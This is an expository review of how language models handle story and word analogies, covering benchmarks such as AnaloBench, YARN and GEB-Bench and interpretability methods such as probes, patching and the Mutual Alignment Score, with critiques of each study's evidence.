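ARN and StoryAnalogy always offer a short list of candidates. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) wanted a task closer to remembering a relevant experience, so *AnaloBench* varies both the length of the stories and the number of candidates. They wrote 340 sentences and grouped them into 47 clusters of mutually analogous sentences. One cluster includes "You can't pour from an empty cup" and "A fallen tree cannot provide shade". Writers had to avoid repeating the topic or wording of the sentence they were matching, and were given three random words to work into the new one. GPT-4 then expanded each sentence into stories of about 10 and 30 sentences.

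In the easier task, a solver chooses from four stories, one of which comes from the same cluster as the source.

| Solver | 1 sentence | 10 sentences | 30 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Claude 2 | 68.2% | 30.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.3% | 46.4% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 66.5% | 60.7% |
| People | 96.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |

Most models fell to around chance on the longest stories. Larger models did better than smaller ones on single sentences, but hardly any better on long stories. Ye and colleagues concluded that language models lack some key mechanism for analogical thinking, but the comparison with people is too uncertain to support that. Three people answered separately, then discussed their disagreements and settled on one answer, so the human scores describe a small group at its best. They answered only 30 of the items with the longest stories. They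 got 22 right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 56 to 86 percent, a range that includes GPT-4's score.

The published figures for these items are also inconsistent. The introduction gives a gap of 28.8 points between people and GPT-4 on the longest stories, while the table of results implies 12.6. On the items that people got right, GPT-4 reportedly scored 22.7 percent, or about 5 out of 22. A score that low would be very unlikely if its true accuracy on such items were 61 percent.

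In the harder task, the solver picks the ten most analogous stories from a list of 200. With the longest stories, the list runs to about 110,000 tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better than random selection on single sentences, but it and Claude 2 were close to random on longer stories. No people did this task because it would have taken them too long. Models of that time had difficulty reading so much text, so the poor results can't be attributed to analogy alone.

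AnaloBench doesn't set surface against structure, because its wrong answers are drawn at random from other clusters, not chosen to resemble the source more than the correct answer does. The level of match also varies between clusters. One cluster contains both "He danced off his sugar high then promptly fell asleep" and a sentence about pleasant weather after a stormy week. Calm follows agitation in both, but dancing and a storm correspond only under a very abstract description. A high score shows that a solver can find a common pattern among unrelated topics, at whatever level the writer had in mind.

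### Using a language model to encode the stories

Khojasteh and colleagues built a program called YARN that compares stories event by event. It is a descendant of the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), but a language model does the encoding that Gentner's team did by hand. For the story about Johnny, it works like this:

1. **Split the story into events.** The model writes a short phrase for each event, such as "Johnny had too many projects" or "Johnny's boss offered a raise". It also records the order in which the events happened, which can differ from the order of telling.
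2. **Describe the events more abstractly.** The model does this in four ways, which the table below illustrates.
3. **Match events between the stories.** The program compares the descriptions, pairs each event in one story with at most one event in the other, and calculates a total score.
4. **Choose the candidate with the highest total.**

| Type of abstraction | What it records | "Too many projects" | "Offered a raise" |
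|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The general meaning of the event | Tasks workload | Work reward |
| Evaluative | Whether it is a state, action or outcome, and good or bad for the main character | Struggle (a bad state) | Gain (a good outcome) |
| Narrative arc | Its place in the plot | Main event | Conclusion |
| Stage | A summary of all the events in the same part of the plot | Work overload | Reward for dedication |

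To match events, the program takes two events $a$ and $b$ from the source and two events $c$ and $d$ from a candidate. It turns their descriptions into embeddings and calculates

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\cos(a, c) + \cos(b, d)],$$

where the cosine is higher for more similar embeddings. Starting from the best-scoring combinations, it adds others that don't break the one-to-one pairing, and then sums their scores.

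The formula compares $a$ with $c$ and $b$ with $d$, but unlike SME, it does not compare the link between $a$ and $b$ with the link between $c$ and $d$. The program therefore cannot match one CAUSE relation with another. Information about causes enters only indirectly, through labels such as "outcome".

The total also depends on length, as it does in SME. Seven matched events contain up to 21 pairs of events, but five contain only 10. The published formula doesn't correct for this, so a candidate with more events can win even if each event matches less well.

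### Results with and without abstraction

Khojasteh and colleagues tested YARN with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they gave the same models the lists of events and asked them to match the stories themselves.

| Method | StoryAnalogy questions | ARN, near analogies | ARN, far analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen, direct answer | 37% | 52% | 52% |
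| Qwen, step by step | 41% | 79% | 42% |
| YARN with Qwen, no abstraction | 17% | 67% | 24% |
| YARN with Qwen, conceptual | 41% | 67% | 46% |
| YARN with Qwen, conceptual and evaluative | 46% | 63% | 47% |
| Llama, direct answer | 23% | 76% | 42% |
| Llama, step by step | 28% | 75% | 41% |
| YARN with Llama, no abstraction | 16% | 66% | 20% |
| YARN with Llama, conceptual | 42% | 64% | 46% |
| YARN with Llama, conceptual and evaluative | 45% | 62% | 45% |

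Abstraction clearly helps on the StoryAnalogy questions, where it raises YARN's score from below chance to well above it. On far analogies in ARN, it roughly doubles the score, but only to just below chance. Without abstraction, YARN compares the original wording and so usually picks the story with the more familiar setting. Abstraction removes most of this bias, but a score just below chance is no evidence that YARN can find the analogy.

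YARN also does not beat its own language model overall on ARN. The simple average of the near and far scores is about 57 percent for YARN with Qwen and conceptual abstraction, and about 61 percent for Qwen reasoning step by step. Qwen's accuracy on near analogies also depends on the question. It got 88 percent right with a direct answer when it read the stories as sentences and looked for a high-level message, but 52 percent when it had to match events. Khojasteh and colleagues take this drop as evidence that finding a message and aligning events are different abilities.

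On the far–near questions, conceptual abstraction reached at most 42 percent, even in its most general form. YARN rose above chance in all four ARN categories only when it reduced each story to a single phrase, which left nothing to align, so the program was just comparing two summaries. In another preliminary experiment, Khojasteh and colleagues scored matches with a method that checks whether one statement supports or contradicts another, and got 60 percent of far–near questions right. Both results would be expected if ARN rewards comparing messages.

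### Where the encoding goes wrong

Most of YARN's errors with events and descriptions would also have been possible for a person encoding the Karla stories:

- **Events:** the model sometimes left events out, repeated them or invented them. From a story in which a husband realises that his wife is good to be with, it added that he *decided* to stay with her.
- **Level of description:** it described "Their second anniversary is tomorrow" as "relationship-anniversary", which is too close to the original wording to match a raise at work. In context, the anniversary shows that the new relationship has succeeded.
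- **Purpose:** it described telling a joke as "message speech", although the character in the story was using humour to cope with difficulty.
- **Causes:** it often misjudged whether an event was a state or the outcome of something earlier. "My jacket tore apart" could be either, depending on what came before.

The matching step can also introduce errors by pairing an event with its opposite. For example, "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" have similar embeddings because they share most of their words.

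Using a language model removes one worry about hand-coding, since the model isn't told which stories are supposed to match. But YARN describes each story separately, so it can't adapt its descriptions to the comparison the way people did with the ambiguous drawn creature. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest describing both stories together in future versions. That might produce better matches, but it would also let the model adjust its descriptions to make any two stories look alike.

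Their tests also can't show how a stronger encoder would perform. Both models have only about 8 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably make fewer mistakes in all of these categories.

### Patterns in the way a story is told

*GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pattern the same while changing both the content and the medium. It presents 25 patterns, including recursion, symmetry and tiling, in pictures, diagrams, stories and mathematical statements. In one type of question, a model sees a picture and chooses which of four stories has the same pattern. For example, a picture of identical cubbyholes matches a story that repeats one sentence template, because both are examples of tiling.

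| Model | Name the pattern in a story | Match a picture to a story | Match a story to a mathematical statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 4% | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9% | 43.8% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91.7% | 66.2% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.9% | 71.9% | 82.6% |

Models sometimes failed to match items even when they could name the pattern in each one. Gemini 3.8 Flash correctly identified tiling in the picture of cubbyholes and the patterns in all four stories, but chose the wrong story. This suggests that even recent models can recognise a structure without using it in a comparison. GPT-5.5 may have had an advantage on the picture-to-story questions because it wrote the stories.

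GEB-Bench doesn't test the conflict between surface and structure as ARN does. The wrong stories have different patterns from the correct one, but Zhang and colleagues selected them for similar length, not for sharing content with the picture. The patterns also lie in how a story is told. In a story with mirror symmetry, the lines repeat in reverse order around the centre, whatever its events and their causes. The benchmark therefore tests a kind of relational structure, but not the causal structure that separates Gentner's surface matches from her analogy matches.

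### Far analogies with near distractors in 2026

The low scores on far–near questions come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4 from 2023, or tiny by current standards, such as those in YARN. Newer models do much better on ARN's stories. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked most of the stories that shared a source's proverb above those that didn't. The lists included distractors that resembled the source, so the models could not have done this by surface similarity alone. The study used longer lists because ARN's usual format, with one source and two candidates, was "trivially solvable" in preliminary tests.

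That is hard to reconcile with YARN's below-chance results on the same benchmark, unless the preliminary tests used much stronger models or easier distractors. The study doesn't identify the models it tested. Its ranking scores also combine near and far analogies, so they don't show how often a current model picks a far analogy over a near distractor. Leading models probably now do so most of the time on ARN, well above GPT-4's original performance, but the combined scores don't support an exact figure.

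Far analogies remain difficult in other formats. *ARCANA* (2026) tests whether solvers can apply real-world concepts and physical phenomena to abstract symbolic puzzles, and reports that current models score substantially lower than people. This result doesn't contradict the progress on ARN, because the puzzles require solvers to work out and apply a rule, which is harder than choosing between two finished stories.

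Progress on ARN may also partly reflect training on the benchmark, which has been public since 2023. To test whether models compare causes as well as messages, researchers would need far–near questions in which both candidates illustrate the source story's proverb but only one shares the source story's causal structure.

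## Looking for structural matches inside a model

A model that picks the right story may have compared causes, or it may have matched the events, followed the order of telling or noticed similar grammar. Its answer would be the same in each case. Better-controlled stories can rule out these alternatives one at a time. Some researchers instead look inside the model at the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

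A language model splits a text into tokens and represents each one as a long list of numbers called activations. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer revises them using information from other tokens. If a model represents what causes what in a story, that information must be somewhere in its activations, but nobody can find it just by reading the numbers.

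### Probes and their limits

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual procedure. To look for causal matches, a researcher would give the model many pairs of stories, record the activations $h$ at one layer, and label each pair by whether its causes match. A linear probe learns a constant $b$ and a list of weights $w$, one for each number in $h$, and predicts a match when $w \cdot h + b$ is positive. If the probe also labels new pairs correctly, the activations at that layer contain information that distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones.

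A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations. Belinkov and two colleagues trained models on data in which some property never varied, so knowing it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

A probe may also detect a different property from the one the researcher intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may only be recognising individual words. In the published examples from the 1993 story sets, the causes and the order in which events are told change together, so a probe trained to detect matching causes might detect matching order instead.

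A powerful probe can memorise its training examples. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the probe trained on real labels. If the accuracy were 90 percent on real labels and 85 percent on random ones, most of the success would come from the probe's own learning.

To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answers change. One method removes the direction $w$ that the probe relies on:

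$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

For example, removing the component of $h$ = (3, 4) along $w$ = (1, 0) leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse, it probably relied on something in that direction. If nothing changes, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Another method, patching, copies activations from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend using probes to suggest hypotheses and interventions like these to test them.

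### Locating the relation between two words

In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) applied several such methods to word analogies. One item reads "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", and the answer is George Orwell. They tested Llama-2-13B, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

Lee and colleagues kept an item only if the model could name the author of each book when asked directly. Because the items had to require an analogy, they also dropped those the model could solve without "Jane Austen" or without the whole first pair. This removed many that a model could answer by association alone. For each model, they then sampled 500 analogies it had solved and 500 it had failed.

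They first blocked the last token from taking information directly from a chosen earlier word, across a band of layers spanning a fifth of the model. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers noticeably reduced accuracy, so the model was using information from those positions to answer, while blocking "Persuasion" made little difference. On items the model got wrong, blocking "as" in the early and middle layers also often changed the answer.

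To find out what those positions contained, Lee and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that uses a model to translate its own activations into text. They copied the activations for "Jane Austen" into a new prompt, which began with examples such as "Japan is to Tokyo: capital of" and ended with "Persuasion is to" and the copied activations. If the model continued with "author of", they counted the relation as present. A different prompt tested whether the activations identified Jane Austen herself.

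Information about the separate entities was present in both solved and failed items, but the relation appeared much less often in the failed ones. This suggests that failures come from missing relations rather than missing facts about books and authors.

However, the new prompts gave the model a lot of help. The prompt for "1984" included George Orwell, so a model could work out "author of" even if the copied activations only identified the book. This help doesn't explain why solved and failed items differed, but the two groups may have contained different relations, some easier to name than others.

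### Extracting a relation and applying it

Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the model's failures on items about authors, composers and official languages. They replaced the first pair in each failed item with a pair from a solved item that used the same relation. If the model still failed, they copied the activations of the second term, such as "Jane Austen", into the position of "as".

| Repair | Gemma-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-2-13B |
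|---|---|---|---|
| Failures fixed by a new first pair | 38.4% | 35.6% | 32.3% |
| Remaining failures fixed by patching | 38.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Failures fixed overall | 61.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |

The new first pair fixed only about a third of the failures. These models process text from left to right, so their activations for "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as" can't depend on the words that come next. A first pair from a solved item therefore gives the model exactly the activations that led to a correct answer there. If poor extraction of the relation were the main problem, the new pair should have fixed most of the failures. Applying the relation to a new word seems to have been the bigger obstacle. Lee and colleagues contrast this with research showing that people mostly find an analogy easy to complete once they have the relation.

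Lee and colleagues conclude from the patching result that "as" often fails to pass the relation on. But the activations at "as" also come before the third word. If the researchers patched the items with the new first pair, the activations at "as" were already the same as in the solved item, where they were good enough for the model to answer correctly. In that case, the failure must begin when the model reaches the third word, and patching may help by making the relation easier to pick up.

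The patching figures are also somewhat optimistic. Lee and colleagues tried copying from every layer into every layer and reported the best combination. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, which gives 2,304 combinations, and the best of so many will look good partly by luck.

### The Mutual Alignment Score

For stories, Lee and colleagues used 360 multiple-choice questions from StoryAnalogy. They removed the two random stories from each question, leaving the correct story and a distractor with similar nouns. They tested each model on every question with the two answers in both orders, and counted a question as solved only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would solve a quarter of the questions. The chat versions of Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B solved 42 and 55 percent, respectively, and Gemma-2-9B solved 61 percent.

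Lee and colleagues tested whether a linear probe could distinguish source stories paired with their correct match from those paired with the distractor. In layers 20 to 30 of the Qwen model, probes averaged 82.9 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents analogical structure separately from similar wording. But the distractors were selected for having nouns like the source's, so a probe could do well by classifying pairs with similar nouns as distractors. Reporting how well noun similarity alone separates the pairs would show how much of the probes' accuracy it could explain.

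Their Mutual Alignment Score (MAS) measures how well the tokens of two stories pair up. Suppose that the source has $m$ tokens and the candidate has $n$. At a given layer, the method calculates the cosine similarity between every source token and every candidate token. Two tokens form a mutual best match if each is the other's most similar token. Then

$$\text{MAS} = \frac{\text{number of mutual best matches}}{\min(m, n)}.$$

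Here is an example with invented similarities, treating each word as one token. The source is "acid dissolves rock" and the candidate is "seawater erodes metal":

| | seawater | erodes | metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **acid** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **dissolves** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **rock** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

"Dissolves" and "erodes" are each other's best match, and so are "rock" and "metal". "Acid" is most similar to "metal", but "metal" is more similar to "rock", so "acid" has no mutual match. The score is 2/3, or about 0.67.

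On questions the models solved, the source had a higher MAS with the correct story than with the distractor, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. On questions they failed, the distractor scored higher in most layers, and the correct story scored slightly higher only in the middle layers. The differences were also smaller overall. In one solved example about the respiratory system, "water" paired with "air" and "house" with "lungs".

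Repeated nouns should favour the distractor, so in the solved questions the correct story must have matched the source well enough in other ways to overcome this. But the score includes every token, so "the" and full stops can raise it, and some correct answers in StoryAnalogy copy the source's grammar. The failed questions also include some that a model got right in one order and wrong in the other, so not every failure means that the model preferred the distractor.

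Lee and colleagues didn't test whether changing the alignment changes the answers, so good alignment may help a model find the answer, or it may just be a sign of an easy question.

### Ranking stories that share a proverb

McGovern and colleagues compared probes with prompts in *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026). For each source story from ARN, a method had to rank candidates so that those that illustrated the same proverb came first.

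They scored the rankings by mean average precision (MAP). Suppose that a list of four candidates contains two matches, and a method ranks the matches first and third. Precision at the first match is 1, because the only story so far is a match. Precision at the second is 0.67, because two of the three stories so far are matches. The average precision is the mean of these two values, 0.83, and MAP is the mean of the average precisions for all the source stories.

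On this measure, probes of small Llama 3 models scored about .35, as did small open-weight models prompted for a ranking. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about .82 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the small models encode narrative analogies only weakly.

Whether .35 is a poor score depends on the lists. If $R$ of the $N$ candidates match and a method ranks them at random, its expected average precision is

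$$\frac{1}{N}\left[H_N + \frac{R-1}{N-1}\,(N - H_N)\right], \quad \text{where } H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \ldots + \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

Some lists must have contained several matches, because a related score that counts only the first match was higher, at about .45. (With a single match per list, the two scores would be equal.) With three matches per list, chance would be:

| Candidates in the list | Chance level |
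|---|---|
| 10 | .45 |
| 14 | .35 |
| 50 | .13 |
| 871 (every other story in the filtered collection) | .01 |

A score of .35 could therefore be no better than chance if the lists were short, or far above chance if they were long. Cosine similarity between the same activations, which requires no training, is a more useful comparison. For the Llama model with 1 billion parameters, cosine similarity scored .32 and the trained probes scored .35, so training the probes on which stories shared a proverb added very little.

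A model may contain the information even when a probe scores low. The probes received each story as a single vector, which may have lost details that the model kept in separate tokens. The strongest models might also represent these stories differently, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are closed, so outside researchers can't record their activations. The score of .82 is evidence that they can often rank the stories well, but it doesn't explain how they do it.

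McGovern and colleagues got a very different result when the task was to find phrases that mirrored one another in Augustine's Latin sermons. Probes of a small Llama model scored .93, while prompting the small models gave only .17 to .18. They interpret this as knowledge that the models have but can't use when prompted. However, a method that used only the distance between the phrases scored .98. The probes may have been detecting position in the text, which would make their high score weak evidence that the model recognises rhetorical structure.

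### Separating causes from events

None of these measurements isolates higher-order relations. The items about books and authors require only one first-order relation. StoryAnalogy doesn't separate events from causes, so the correct story could have a higher MAS just because its events match better. The matching stories in ARN don't have to share events or causes.

MAS also tests only part of a structural match. It pairs tokens one to one but, unlike the Structure-Mapping Engine, doesn't check that matching relations have matching arguments. "Acid dissolved the rock, so plants grew" and "Plants grew, so acid dissolved the rock" contain the same events with cause and effect reversed, so their words could still pair up almost perfectly. Because activations depend on context, the reversal might disturb some pairs, but the scoring method doesn't guarantee this.

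Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, avoided the problem of uncontrolled stories by training small models on invented facts. Two groups of entities had the same pattern of relations, and a model had to match each entity in one group to its counterpart in the other. It succeeded after the vectors for corresponding entities had become aligned. It could then map each entity to its counterpart by adding roughly the same vector, much as in the parallelogram model. In pretrained language models, a similar alignment developed from layer to layer. The researchers describe this as reasoning about "relations between relations", but no relation in their data takes another relation as an argument, so in Gentner's terms the models matched patterns of first-order relations.

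A test for higher-order relations would apply the same measurements to stories that differ only in their causal links. Inani and colleagues came closest when they compared BERT embeddings on 18 of the 1993 sets. But they reduced each story to one vector, and the correct stories also tended to present events in the same order as the source. It would be better to start with stories like the two about the drug firm, which have the same main clauses but different reasons.

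A full set would pair each source with four variants. Different explanations predict different patterns of alignment:

| What the alignment reflects | Expected scores with the source |
|---|---|
| Objects | Literal-similarity and surface matches score highest. |
| First-order relations | All four variants score about the same. |
| Higher-order relations | Literal-similarity and analogy matches score highest. |

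A researcher could test a probe in a similar way, by training it to distinguish literal-similarity matches from surface matches, then testing whether it can distinguish analogies from first-order-only matches in other sets. The probe couldn't succeed by detecting similar characters, because the characters are equally similar in both kinds of pair in each comparison. The order in which events are told would also have to stay the same. This test would need hundreds of sets, since 18 sets provide only 36 training pairs. One attention head in a model like Qwen2.5-14B outputs 128 numbers, enough for a linear probe to fit almost any labelling of 36 pairs perfectly.

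Patching could then show whether the model uses what the probe finds. In one drug-firm story, the firm declines to share its profits because it wants to keep them, and in the other because it has lost a year's sales. A researcher could copy the activations for one reason into the other story and see whether the model changes its choice. As a control, the researcher could also copy activations between two wordings of the same reason. If the model changed its choice there too, it would be reacting to the disturbance from copying rather than to the firm's reason.
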